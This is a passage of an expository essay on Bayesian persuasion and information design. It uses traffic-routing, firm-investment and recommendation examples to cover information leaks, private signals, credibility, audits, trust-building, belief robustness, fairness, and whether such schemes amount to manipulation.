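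Every driver has a reason to compare messages, but if they all do, the average trip goes back to 2.4 hours. If up to 23% of drivers know whether the day is good or bad, the authority can still keep traffic at the optimum by sending fewer of the others to road 1 on bad days. The others then average 2.35 hours. Above 23%, the message "road 1" becomes such weak evidence of a bad day that the remaining drivers would stop following it.

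Leaks are often partial. In *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) study a sender with several channels, such as a politician who uses several news outlets, where each receiver follows only some of them. They prove that this sender does as well as one who can message each receiver privately, unless some receiver sees every channel that another sees. Galperti and Perego had already found a similar result for people on a network.

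The proof uses a cipher. Suppose four people sit in a circle, and each sees their own message and those of both neighbours. To advise person 1 alone, the sender puts a 0 or 1 in each of the three messages that person 1 sees. The numbers are random, except that their sum is even for "invest" and odd for "stay out". Person 1 adds them up to read the advice. Each of the other three people misses one number and so learns nothing about it. The sender can do this for everyone at once, and six channels are enough for 20 people if each follows a different three. But the cipher protects the advice only if people pass raw messages no more than one step and don't reveal what they decoded.

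A one-way leak does more damage. Suppose firm 2 sees firm 1's message, but firm 1 doesn't see firm 2's, and ε is −0.1. Under the old private scheme, firm 2 would know the state was bad whenever it alone heard "invest". The government's best remaining scheme misleads each firm in 18% of bad states, the same as a public announcement. If the government needs only one of two to adopt and the persuasion levels are 30%, a one-way leak cuts its chance of success in bad states from 60% to 30%, which is also the chance with a public announcement.

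Finding the best scheme can also be harder with mixed channels than with purely public or purely private ones. Babichenko and colleagues consider a designer who earns a reward for each group in which enough people adopt. With two states and people who ignore one another's choices, a computer can efficiently find the best public scheme and the best private one, but finding the best scheme for mixed channels is NP-hard. For example, a sender who must convince ten people who each follow one outlet, while keeping the news from bystanders who follow several, has to find the ten outlets that reach the fewest bystanders, which is a known hard problem. In a hierarchy where superiors see whatever their subordinates see, a computer can efficiently find a scheme close to the best if the number of states is fixed and the designer's payoff is a sum over individuals.

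People who talk may also act together. Shaki, Gan and Kraus (2024), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities*, call a scheme stable if no group up to a given size can switch in a way that every member expects to gain from. Recommendations alone are then no longer enough. Suppose that if two people switch together, one gains 3 and the other loses 1, and only the designer knows who would lose. If each thinks they are equally likely to be the winner or the loser, each expects to gain 1, so both switch. If the designer reveals who would lose, that person refuses and the joint switch doesn't happen. Shaki and colleagues show that the designer should give enough information with its advice to explain why no group would gain by deviating. If people fall into a few types, the best scheme is easy to compute for groups of limited size and NP-hard otherwise.

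### Signals that reveal nothing about other people

A message can reveal what others know even if the recipients don't talk to each other. In an example from *Belief inducibility and informativeness* (Herings, Karos and Kerman, 2023), the sender tells person 2 the state half the time, and sends person 1 one message when it does so and another when it doesn't. Person 1 never learns the state but always knows whether person 2 has. The sender can prevent this by sending person 1 the same message every time.

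The problem is harder to fix when both people learn something about the state. Suppose the state is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person gets a message that is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. Someone who hears "good" then thinks there is a 5/8 chance that the other heard "good" too. *Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) studies signals that are informative about the state but not about each other, and calls them *private private*. For example, two people each get a number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the state is good whenever the numbers add up to more than 1. Someone who sees 0.8 puts the chance of the good state at 80% but still considers every number equally likely for the other person.

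This privacy limits how accurate the signals can be. He and colleagues prove that the amounts of information people get about the state can't add up to more than the total uncertainty about it, which is one bit when the odds are even. If one person learns the state, the others learn nothing. By my calculation, two people with equally good signals can each guess the state correctly at most 79% of the time, and ten people can't average more than 68%. A traffic authority that advised thousands of drivers under this requirement could tell each of them almost nothing.

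The same requirement applies to recommendations about people. Suppose a recommender wants to tell an employer whether an applicant is qualified without revealing the applicant's age. Half the applicants are younger, and 70% of the younger and 30% of the older ones are qualified. Telling the truth would hint at age, since a qualified applicant is probably younger. The best age-neutral recommendation has three grades. In both age groups, 30% of applicants get "qualified", 30% get "unqualified" and 40% get "unclear". The "unclear" group consists of equal numbers of qualified younger people and unqualified older ones. An employer who relies on the grades is right about 80% of applicants instead of all of them. An employer who already knows an applicant's age can tell whether an "unclear" applicant is qualified.

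He and colleagues show that with two states, a single such recommendation is best for every employer. With three or more states, the best recommendation can depend on the employer's goals. They also note that the requirement is the same as *statistical parity*, a fairness rule under which every group gets the same mix of recommendations.

### Rules that outsiders can't check

Receivers can often see how frequently a designer sends each message, but rarely the rule behind the messages. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) calls a scheme credible if the designer can't gain by switching to another rule that sends each message just as often as before. The government that recommended investment to a lone firm 65% of the time passes this test if it cares only about how often the firm invests, because every rule with the same message frequencies produces the same amount of investment. A government that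 mainly wanted investment in bad states would fail, because it could recommend investing in every bad state and 30% of good ones without changing the published frequency of 65%. In the paper's examples, a used-car dealer's best scheme fails the test and a school's passes.

When x is 0.8, the traffic authority's scheme gives the lowest total travel time on each kind of day, so the authority has no reason to depart from it. When x is 0.4, its obedient scheme sends slightly fewer drivers to road 1 than is optimal, so the authority would have a reason to send more once drivers trust it. Publishing the average share of drivers sent to road 1, 42%, removes that reason, because no other split with the same average gives a shorter trip.

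Evidence can partly replace a binding rule. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) covers senders who can only make statements that receivers can verify. Such a sender can't match what it would achieve by committing to a rule if that result depends on chance, as it does in the example with 30% of bad states. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) shows that a sender who runs tests and hides some of the results can earn less than one bound by its rule. In the equilibria of *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), however, a sender reaches its target by disclosing test results, because receivers interpret any unexpected disclosure in a way that hurts the sender.

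Audits are another remedy. In *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), a regulator checks a sender's reports at random and fines it for false ones. If an unchecked false report gains the sender G and a checked one brings a fine of F, lying is unprofitable once the probability of a check exceeds G ÷ (G + F). With a gain of 10 and a fine of 90, the regulator must check more than one report in ten. Audits shift part of the commitment problem from the designer to the regulator, which must commit to the checks because it has no reason to pay for one if it expects honest reports. The fines must also be collectible and the findings verifiable.

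### Learning whether to trust the advice

Drivers who can't see the rule have to judge it by its results, but even honest advice often looks wrong afterwards. In the two-road example with x = 0.8, drivers end up on the slower road on 30% of trips. If the service became careless and that rate rose to 40%, a driver would need about 80 trips to notice with any confidence.

Users learn whether to trust a routing service faster when they pool their experience. In *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling*, a traffic report after each round reveals the state of the roads and every road's travel time. A public rating averages, over all users and past rounds, how much longer the recommended roads took than the alternatives. The share of users who disobey in the next round is proportional to this average, or zero if the advice has saved time. On parallel roads, if following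 the advice is in each user's interest when the other recipients follow it, the share who disobey almost surely converges to zero, however much users distrusted the service at first.

The reverse doesn't hold, because the average can be favourable even when one group always loses. When x is 0, the system optimum sends 45% of drivers to road 1, which then takes six minutes longer than road 2. The 55% on road 2 gain more in total than the 45% lose, so the average is favourable and the model predicts full compliance, even though the advice isn't obedient. Drivers who kept their own records would leave road 1. Publishing separate ratings for each recommended road would expose the problem.

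*An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (Zhu and Savla, 2022) tested the model with 33 students, who each chose among three routes 100 times. Before each choice, a student saw a recommended route, the possible travel times in each state and the average rating from earlier participants. Computers simulated the other drivers. The rating rose from 2.5 to about 4.67 out of 5, and students followed about 87% of recommendations. These results are weak evidence of spontaneous trust, because the instructions told students to follow the advice more often when the rating was higher, the bonus rewarded them for choosing as earlier participants had, and the rating slider started at 5.

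Brown, Nadendla and Das (2025), in *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation*, model trust as the weight a driver gives to the service's travel-time estimate over their own. A driver who expects a route to take 40 minutes and gives half the weight to the service's estimate of 30 will expect 35. The service estimates this weight from the driver's choices and can offer up to three routes in turn, which lets it compromise between the best route for traffic and the driver's favourite. In simulations on road networks from Manhattan and Sioux Falls, this approach reduced both congestion and drivers' travel times compared with other strategies.

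### Beliefs the designer doesn't know

Even a trusted rule can fail if drivers disagree with the authority about how likely a bad day is. With x = 0.8, the best private scheme works for any driver who thinks that between 39% and 78% of days are bad. A driver who thinks one in three days is bad ignores a recommendation to take road 1, because road 2 still looks faster.

Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, look for schemes that remain obedient for every belief within some distance of the authority's own. They prove that the lowest achievable travel time can only rise as that distance grows. In the two-road example, the authority can start with small changes to the shares it sends to road 1:

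| Drivers' beliefs about the share of bad days | To road 1, bad days | To road 1, good days | Added to the average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 65% | 25% | none |
| Anywhere from 33% to 67% | 64% | 23% | 2 seconds |
| Anywhere from 20% to 80% | 70.5% | 13% | about 1 minute |
| Anything | 80% | 0% | 5 minutes |

Full disclosure, in the last row, does not require drivers to agree about the odds, because every driver is on a road that is at least as fast as the other. Hu and Ferguson show that full disclosure is always available on parallel roads unless something rules out the traffic patterns it produces, such as a limit on how many cars may use a road. In that case, there may be no scheme that tolerates any disagreement.

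A designer can also learn what people believe. *Inferring the prior in routing games using public signalling* (2021) proposes doing this from how drivers respond to public messages. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, do it with a single receiver who returns many times. In the lone-firm example, a firm that puts the chance of the good state at q follows a scheme that misleads it in a share p of bad states only if q is at least p ÷ (0.3 + p). By varying p, the government can test whether q is above or below any cutoff. Each test halves the range of possible values, so ten tests narrow it from 100 percentage points to about 0.1. The government then makes its advice slightly more cautious to allow for the remaining error.

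A firm might pretend to be sceptical to get better information later. Li and Lin's method waits a fixed time before acting on each answer, so a firm that cares less about the distant future gains little by lying. The designer's total loss over T rounds, compared with knowing the belief from the start, grows no faster than the square of log T. Methods that estimate the odds from observed frequencies have losses that grow at least as fast as √T, and they wouldn't work here because the firm's belief may not match the true odds. One of Li and Lin's examples is a company that charges for a language model by usage and wants customers to keep using it whether or not it is likely to solve their problem. When a designer learns people's beliefs, easily persuaded firms also lose the protection of having their traits hidden.

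### Equal odds, unequal results

Two drivers who make the same request at the same moment may get different roads, and on a good day the one on road 1 takes half an hour longer. If the authority assigns roads by a lottery that ignores who the drivers are, as in Hu and Ferguson's model, both drivers have the same chance of getting each road. After 250 trips, luck typically shifts a commuter's average by only about 40 seconds a trip, but it doesn't average out for a tourist who drives the route once.

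The theory doesn't require an equal lottery. The authority can keep traffic at the optimum while up to 23% of drivers know what kind of day it is, so a service could sell that knowledge to 23% of drivers. They would average 2.20 hours and everyone else 2.35, but everyone would still do best by following their messages. Total travel time would stay at its minimum, so an authority that looked only at the total wouldn't notice the difference. The inequality has some limit because drivers must be willing to follow their messages, and nobody would agree to take road 1 every day when road 2 is six minutes faster on average.

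### Is it manipulation?

Some people object that a designer who withholds information to change what people do is manipulating them, even if it never lies. Mansour and colleagues replied, in the case of recommenders, that following the advice leaves each person at least as well off, in expectation, as ignoring it. The same holds for any obedient scheme.

But this compares following the advice with ignoring it while everyone else follows it. It is just as important to compare what the person gets under the scheme with what they would get without it, and with what they would get if everyone learned the state.

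| Person | Follows the advice | Ignores it, others follow | No scheme | Everyone learns the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, x = 0.8 (hours, so lower is better) | 2.315 | 2.35 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Firm, ε = −0.1, best private scheme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second user choosing between A and B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Chicken player, Duffy and Feltovich's third scheme | 4.80 | 4.60 | 5.40 | no state |

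The driver does better under the scheme than under any of the alternatives. The firm and the second user are no worse off than they would be without the scheme, but they would prefer openness. The player in the game of chicken would be better off without the mediator, even though following its advice is better than ignoring it. Zhu and Savla note that route advice can also leave drivers worse off than no advice, even when each driver has an interest in following it, and they suggest testing whether people would still follow it.

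A fairer test is whether people would choose the scheme over full disclosure before knowing which message they will get. Drivers would choose it, but the firms and the second user wouldn't. Someone equally likely to be anywhere in a queue of five or more would also choose it. *For the 'Greater Good'* (Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol, 2024) proposes a policy of this kind, which reveals only part of the information to maximise the group's welfare. A scheme that passes the test can still be unacceptable to people who object to the concealment itself, even if they benefit from it.

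People who misjudge the odds can even lose by following the advice. Suppose the lone firm thinks the good state has a 60% chance when the true chance is 50%. It will follow a scheme that misleads it in 45% of bad states, because it expects to break even. It actually loses 0.075 on average, whereas it would have lost nothing by staying out.
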